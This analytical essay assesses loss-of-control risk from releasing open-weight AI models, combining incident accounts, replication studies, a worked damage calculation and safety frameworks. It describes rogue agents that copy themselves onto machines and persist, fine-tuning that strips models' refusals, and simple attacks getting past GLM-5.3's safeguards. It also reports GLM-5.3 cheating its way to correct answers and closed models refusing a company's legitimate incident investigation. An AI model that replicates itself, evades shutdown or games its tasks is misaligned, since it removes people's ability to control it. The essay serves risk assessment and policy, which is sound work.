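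The competition would work without anyone having to find the rogue agent. Suppose an agent does odd jobs to pay rent on the chip it runs on. If a frontier model does the same jobs better and more cheaply, the agent loses its customers, can't pay the rent and stops running. Another reply to the essay points out that open weights give people a model but not the computing power to run many copies of it, so owners of large data centres have an advantage in a long contest. None of this affects an agent that runs on hijacked machines, funds itself through fraud or has a sympathiser who pays its bills.

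Blocking attacks is harder to judge because it depends on the defenders' goal. To ensure that no rogue agent survives anywhere, they would have to secure every machine that could host one. If they secured 99.9% of a million such machines, a thousand would still be available.

Stopping a population from growing takes much less. If each copy would normally set up five others before someone removed it, protecting a little over 80% of the possible hosts would bring that number below one, and the population would shrink. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to set vaccination targets. The arithmetic is somewhat optimistic here, because an adaptive agent does not choose targets at random and unprotected machines tend to cluster on badly run networks. Even so, stronger models could plausibly prevent a large outbreak while failing to eliminate a small one.

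The relative difficulty of attack and defence also matters. In *Two different meanings of "misuse"*, Buck Shlegeris calls abilities "offense-dominant" if they help attackers far more than they help everyone else defend. In his view, giving weak groups more power to do harm is a huge problem only when AI doesn't strengthen defence to a similar degree.

Hacking favors attackers in some ways and defenders in others. An attacker who finds one flaw can use it on every machine that still has it, while each machine's owner has to install the fix. The fix can even show attackers where the flaw is. In one experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users. But a software company can have its best model search for flaws before it sells its software, and one repair can then protect millions of customers. Defenders should therefore do well with new software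 that updates itself and badly with old devices that nobody maintains, which is where a population of rogue agents would most likely run.

Even capable defenders can be slow. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. Many smaller organisations have nobody on call.

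The argument also assumes that the strongest models are under control and that defenders can use them. Neither was true in July 2026. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, and other closed models refused much of the work when Hugging Face asked them for help.

### How Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face confirms in its own account that it turned to an open model for the investigation. It wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

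Hugging Face staff first sent this work to frontier models through commercial services, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

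GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the attack rather than stop it. A separate AI-assisted alarm system had already flagged the break-in, and Hugging Face does not say which model that system used. Without an open model, the company could probably still have done the analysis, but more slowly. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing open models, so it has an interest in showing that they help defenders. Still, it cautions that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

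Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing safeguards for them, but sensitive data would still have to leave the victim's systems. Hugging Face therefore advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

That advice is expensive to follow. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 would need at least ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. One reader of the disclosure asked whether Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one such chip, would be good enough for a smaller company. We can't tell from Hugging Face's experience, though this is the more important question for most potential victims.

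### What open weights add to the study of control

Much of what people know about self-replication comes from open models. The teams at Fudan and Toronto needed a model that their agents could copy, and Yudelson and Ivanov needed one they could retrain to see whether cheating led to worse behavior. None of these researchers needed a developer's permission. METR, by contrast, needed four companies to cooperate so it could study their internal models.

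Researchers with access to the weights can also trace which internal calculations produce a behaviour and change them to see what happens, neither of which a closed service allows. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with opening a nearly frontier-level model to independent safety research. Outsiders can also alter the weights to estimate the most harm a model could do. Tse and colleagues explain that this gives a better estimate than testing with prompts, which shows only the least harm the model might do.

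People have made limited use of this opportunity. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. In the talk, Casper added that developers report too little, and too inconsistently, for anyone to connect their training choices with later harm. Tse and colleagues accept that outside scrutiny helps only if enough people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

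In a 2024 statement quoted in the "No Plan" essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models "should be significantly safer" against unintended harm, including unintended self-replication, because so many people can examine them. He compared them to open-source software, which he considers more secure for the same reason.

The comparison with ordinary software is weak in two ways. A programmer can find the faulty line in a program and correct it, but nobody can find and fix a model's flaws by reading its billions of weights. A correction also does nothing about copies that are already running out of control. Scrutiny is therefore more likely to make the next model safer than to contain the current one.

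That is still a real benefit, and closed developers share it when they adopt methods that outsiders developed on open models. But it doesn't require every new frontier model to be public, because researchers can learn a great deal from an open model that is some months old or from private access to a new one. Anyone who measures the marginal risk of a release should measure its marginal benefit the same way, against the open models that researchers already have.

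Open weights also make defenders less dependent on a few companies. If banks, hospitals and cloud companies all guard their systems with the same two or three closed models, one hidden flaw or one overcautious safeguard will affect all of them at once. An open model from a different developer gives them an alternative. AI companies could also benefit by having another developer's model monitor their agents. This protection is weaker if everyone chooses the same open model.

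### The dispute over restricting open weights

According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. Anthropic did not sign. The essay treats the political case for openness as serious, because only an open model can really belong to its user.

That same month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". OpenAI signed the letter, which is evidence against this, at least for its public position. Sacks cited the Hugging Face case and said the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. This is a complaint about closed models' refusals, which their developers could change without publishing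 any weights.

The "No Plan" essay doubts that governments could restrict open models even if they wanted to. It does not favour regulating them today, but warns that people who expect to "ban open source models" later may be unable to. A ban would have to be global, because a serious loss of control in one country could harm all the others, and companies would move their work to wherever open models remained legal. The United States, the European Union, China and Russia would all have to agree in the months before open models caught up, and even then weights might leak.

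Enforcement is the most troubling part. Decades of laws against piracy have not stopped people from sharing films, and much harsher laws have not removed images of child sexual abuse from the internet. The essay argues that governments would need severe penalties and extreme surveillance to keep people from using a model already in circulation. It mentions philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined "High-Tech Panopticon" but considers such a system unrealistic unless a catastrophe comes first.

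The best answer is that these examples are about possession, and a government could restrict publication instead. Few organisations can train a frontier model. Barnett estimates that it may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train one but only a few to run it. A restriction on publication would still need the agreement of every country with a leading developer, which would be hard to get, but it would not require mass surveillance, because governments would not have to search people's homes for models that were never released.

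The essay also claims that one powerful open model creates roughly the same risk as a whole class of them. This is nearly right for a determined attacker, who needs only one model. It is less convincing for accidents, which depend on how many agents people run and how carefully they run them. An incomplete restriction could still reduce accidents.

Barnett starts from the same difficulty and concludes that governments should act early. The paper covers "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include any that people could modify to cause catastrophic harm or to help build other models that would. It rates the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse. People could probably run the model on groups of chips too small for any government to track.

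If the model could also spread by itself, the remedies would be extreme. Barnett cites a RAND report on setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail. Barnett also notes that some systems might spread widely and still be unable to do large-scale harm, which may well be true of agents running on television boxes. To avoid needing such drastic measures, Barnett wants governments to track AI chips, favour cloud access over selling chips to small buyers, and prepare the means to limit training under international inspection.

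One can accept that release is irreversible and still object to the caution Barnett recommends. Barnett does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous and admits that nobody knows how to recognise the threshold in advance. Barnett therefore advises caution before the evidence is clear. Applied to open weights, this advice could count against almost any release of a stronger model. Researchers and defenders would then certainly lose the benefits of release, in exchange for protection against a danger that might be far off.

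Barnett's reasoning also applies to closed models. The paper rates merely developing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because its developer could never prove that it had deleted every copy. A government that accepted this reasoning would also limit training at closed companies, as Barnett proposes. A ban on open weights alone would not cover the most capable systems. Releasing the weights still makes the problem much worse, because inspectors can watch one company that they know has the model, but not thousands of unknown people who have downloaded it.

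*Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends waiting to campaign for a ban. It predicts that a campaign now would use up its supporters' political influence and fail, while governments will act quickly after the first small disaster. For loss of control, this strategy depends on people noticing the first serious incident and being able to clean it up. A later ban would not stop agents that were already running, and defenders would have to find them machine by machine.

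## How to combine the estimates and decide on a release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to judge the risk of rogue agents before release, using whatever evidence exists by then. The developer can use the damage formula, N × R × H × P × D, to combine that evidence. All the figures in the comparison below are invented to show how the calculation works.

### Three releases compared

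Suppose that agents running on existing open models produce these results in a year:

| Case | Deployments (N) | Go rogue (R) | Find a host (H) | Persist (P) | Persistent rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget attack | 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Surrendered control | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Unprompted departure | 10 million | 1 in a million | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |

R is 100% for a fire-and-forget attack by definition. H is highest for surrendered control because some operators supply the hardware. In the other cases, H is well below the success rates in Palisade's tests, because the targets in those tests had no defences. If each persistent agent does $200,000 of damage on average (D), the yearly total is about $2 million.

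A developer now publishes one of three models. An "equal" model is no better than the open models people already have, and most of its users switch from one of those. It attracts a few new users, so N rises by 2% and nothing else changes.

A "frontier-level" model matches the best closed models available to the public. For such a model, N rises by 20%, the chance that an agent finds a host without an operator's help rises from 5% to 20%, the chance of persisting doubles, and damage per agent rises to $300,000.

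A "self-spreading" model can copy itself onto defended machines without help. H rises to 60%, or 80% where an operator has given up control, and P rises to 50%. N and D are the same as for the frontier-level model.

| Release | Fire-and-forget agents | Surrendered-control agents | Unprompted agents | Added damage a year | Added damage without fire-and-forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.051 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
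| Frontier-level | 48 | 12 | 0.48 | $16 million | $2.7 million |
| Self-spreading, before any copying | 360 | 48 | 3.6 | $121 million | $14 million |

The equal model adds risk only through N. H matters most for the frontier-level model. If H had stayed at its old level, total damage would be about $7 million instead of $18 million.

The figures for the self-spreading model don't account for its agents multiplying, which is its main danger. If the number of persistent agents doubled every three days for a month, the initial 412 would become about 420,000. Even if each copy did only a hundredth of the usual damage, the total would be about $1.3 billion. Another ten days of growth would multiply that by ten, unless the copies ran out of machines, so the total depends most on how long the outbreak lasts.

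Counting deliberately launched agents as misuse removes half of the equal model's added damage and five-sixths of the frontier-level model's. If surrendered control also counts as misuse, as some people would argue, only unprompted departures remain, and they account for less than 1% of the added damage in each row. With these figures, two people may agree about every event and still disagree about whether a frontier-level release adds a lot of loss-of-control risk or almost none, simply because they classify the events differently.

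The classification matters much less for the self-spreading model, because its 3.6 unprompted agents would take only about 20 days longer than the 360 deliberate ones to reach the same number of copies.

R for unprompted departures is the least certain input. If it were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the frontier-level model would produce as many persistent agents by accident as through fire-and-forget attacks. No one has run an experiment that can distinguish between those two rates.

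*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which scores 13 frontier models, also treats the risk as a combination of factors. It defines loss of control as occurring only when a model has a misaligned motive, can do harm and evades monitoring, all at the same time. By that definition, a model that lacks any one of these is fairly safe. This is less reassuring for an open model, because a person can supply the motive and an agent on a private machine may have no monitoring to evade.

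The comparison also assumes that no one else would have published a similar model. If another developer would have published one three months later, holding back the frontier-level model would avoid about $4 million of damage instead of $16 million. With a seven-month gap, it would avoid about $9 million. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cautions against inferring this gap directly from the capability lag, because the time between release dates is not the same as the time a particular user needs to find a substitute.

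### What a developer can test before release

A developer can measure some of these inputs, though not equally well. Four tests would help most.

To estimate the risk from **the worst version that fine-tuning can produce**, the developer removes the model's refusals, trains it to replicate and stay online, and measures how well it does both. The result depends on how much skill and money the developer assumes for the test. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that ordinary users can download whatever the more skilled groups publish. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time, before testing begins. That scheme covers only misuse, so a loss-of-control test also needs a description of the careless operator, who may have one rented chip, no monitoring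 and an agent that runs unattended for weeks.

The replication test should use a good harness and cover the whole process, from finding a machine to producing a copy that makes another copy. Some of the machines should have ordinary defences. The agent should also be able to retry, since the Toronto worm spread much further than Palisade's single attempts would suggest. Air and colleagues used 22 versions of their instructions, an easy precaution against mistaking a badly worded prompt for a lack of ability.

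To test how an altered model behaves unprompted, the developer fine-tunes several copies on the kinds of harmless data that users choose, including coding tasks with loopholes, and then gives them ordinary jobs in which copying themselves or breaking a rule would help. This test can reveal a bad tendency but can't rule out a rare one, because ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without bad behaviour. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

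Making and testing each altered copy also takes computing time. Casper and colleagues consider evaluating thousands of altered models an unsolved problem, so a developer has to choose a few alterations that many people are likely to make.

**The smallest hardware that runs the model** determines how many machines could host a rogue copy. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B ran on one data-centre chip and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two. The German site KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, which would fit on three 80-gigabyte chips. If GLM-5.3 has the same 744 billion weights as its predecessor, that is less than a third of a byte per weight. Compressing a model this heavily usually makes it less capable, so the developer should repeat the replication test on the compressed version rather than combine the full model's skill with the compressed model's hardware needs.

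Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the developer materially changes the training, the model's tools or the form of release.

### The gpt-oss study and later releases

OpenAI ran an early version of the first test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

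The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others. It was usually a little better than existing open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and every version scored below o3. No model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

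These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, but they also recommended looking at absolute risk, because small increases can accumulate over a series of releases.

The study did not test for loss of control. It chose from the three categories that OpenAI's safety framework tracked, which were biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). It left out self-improvement because the model was far from the level of concern and a little more training was unlikely to change that. The framework did not track replication, and the study did not measure persistence or unprompted behaviour either.

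The hacking results are still relevant to H. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early, which would also hinder an agent trying to install itself elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones, far too many for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. But they used simple harnesses and acknowledged that better ones might have improved the results. This is indirect evidence that gpt-oss was poor at replicating itself in August 2025, and it doesn't apply to later models.

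Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks but presented no tests comparable to OpenAI's. They also object that OpenAI's approach relied on the company's own framework and had no outside oversight.

The release of GLM-5.3 a year later was more cautious. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after announcing the model, to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KIberblick reports that, according to the model card, the model's hacking skill grew faster than Z.ai expected. Axios adds that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find security flaws, so it must have expected the skill to improve, if not by that much.

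Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the finding is plausible. It matters most for unskilled users, because skilled users could remove even strong refusals. Stronger refusals therefore would not have made GLM-5.3 safe to publish.

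Refusals also don't show how a model behaves during ordinary work. The security company Irregular examined this in GLM-5.3 after its release. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model violated its instructions in some tests. The article appeared two months after the weights were released. A developer could run this sort of test during a two-week delay before release, while it can still change its decision.

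### What current frameworks and rules require

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or offering the model through its own service first. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only other organisations, such as hosting sites, can do much about it.

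Tse and colleagues want stricter boundaries for open models than for closed ones, because more people can alter an open model and nobody controls where it runs. They also ask how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable in one year and not in another. They expect the most testing for models that exceed the closed frontier, less for models that match it, and the least for models well behind it. Under this scheme, the equal model in the worked example would probably be green, the frontier-level model yellow and the self-spreading model red.

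The red lines come from a companion document, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line gives early warning of one. The framework sets separate red lines for loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. Tests for such lines already exist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the laboratory's earlier framework to self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception.

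Framework 2.0 manages yellow-zone models largely by checking customers' identities, filtering requests and overseeing deployment, none of which a developer can do after publishing the weights. The open-weight framework therefore restricts release. But it does not list loss of control among the risks to identify, so a developer could follow every step and reach the red-line decision without testing for replication. A developer that uses it should add those tests.

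*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in a new official Chinese standards roadmap about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Tse and colleagues report that the standards committee TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and name prohibited uses. Those measures might make operators more careful, but they wouldn't stop an agent that nobody controls.

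The European Union's rules come closer to covering the whole problem. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that signatories must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A developer's framework reproduced by METR (2025) uses the same four. Signatories must follow a structured process to identify risks, taking account of the model's characteristics (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025). They must also set measurable limits for each risk and explain how these limits guide their decisions (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025).

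A developer that publishes a model's weights still has duties under EU law if the model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm. Tse and colleagues list evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity among those duties. Someone who alters a model becomes responsible as its provider if the change significantly affects its abilities, generality or systemic risk. These rules leave gaps, because the original developer can report only the incidents it hears about, and a hobbyist whose fine-tuning accidentally makes a model less cautious may not realise that anything significant has changed.

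Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile reduced the role of replication in their frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter level of protection against misuse and theft, for models capable of autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version made this ability a "checkpoint" instead, and that the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic explained in 2024 that reaching the checkpoint should lead to further evaluation, not automatically to stronger safeguards.

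OpenAI moved replication from a tracked category to a research category in April 2025, so it no longer delays a release. OpenAI said it did this because research categories don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the ability. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason now that Palisade and others have published replication tests.

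Both decisions make more sense for closed models, because an agent would first have to get the weights out of the company. But OpenAI used the same categories to decide which dangers to test in gpt-oss, only four months after it had demoted replication.

Many leading open-model developers had no published safety framework to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Meta and Nvidia but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. Z.ai has since co-written a framework with Concordia AI.

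Petropoulos and colleagues want common standards with several tiers of access, under which some weights would go only to verified users for approved purposes. That would keep more of the benefits of openness than a ban. But a limited release can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did, so a developer should use this option only if it could tolerate the model leaking.

### Common errors

A common mistake is to test only the version the developer plans to publish. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but it beat the human experts' score after OpenAI trained it further. Refusals also more than halved Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's measured success rate in Palisade's replication test.

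Some assessments apply a closed model's risk threshold to an open-weight model. Suppose a company accepts a certain level of replication skill in a closed model because it expects to detect and cut off nine out of ten rogue agents. If it releases the weights of a model with the same skill, it loses that protection, and ten times as many agents keep running. Hosting companies may catch some of them, but the developer should not assume they will catch nine out of ten.

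A model's ability to copy itself is also easy to mistake for its propensity to do so. Researchers told Qwen3.6-27B to copy itself, and it made a working copy in a third of the runs in which it tried. Using that third as R for the 12 million ordinary deployments in the frontier-level example would give four million rogue agents a year instead of 12.

Finally, people often ignore the open models already available. In the worked example, the equal model's agents do about $2 million of damage a year, but only about $40,000 of that is new. Comparing its release with a world without open models would overstate its effect about fiftyfold. A developer can also abuse this argument to understate a new model's effect, by comparing it with the public test scores of older models that nobody could run as agents. In a fair comparison, the old and new models have the same harness, fine-tuning and hardware.
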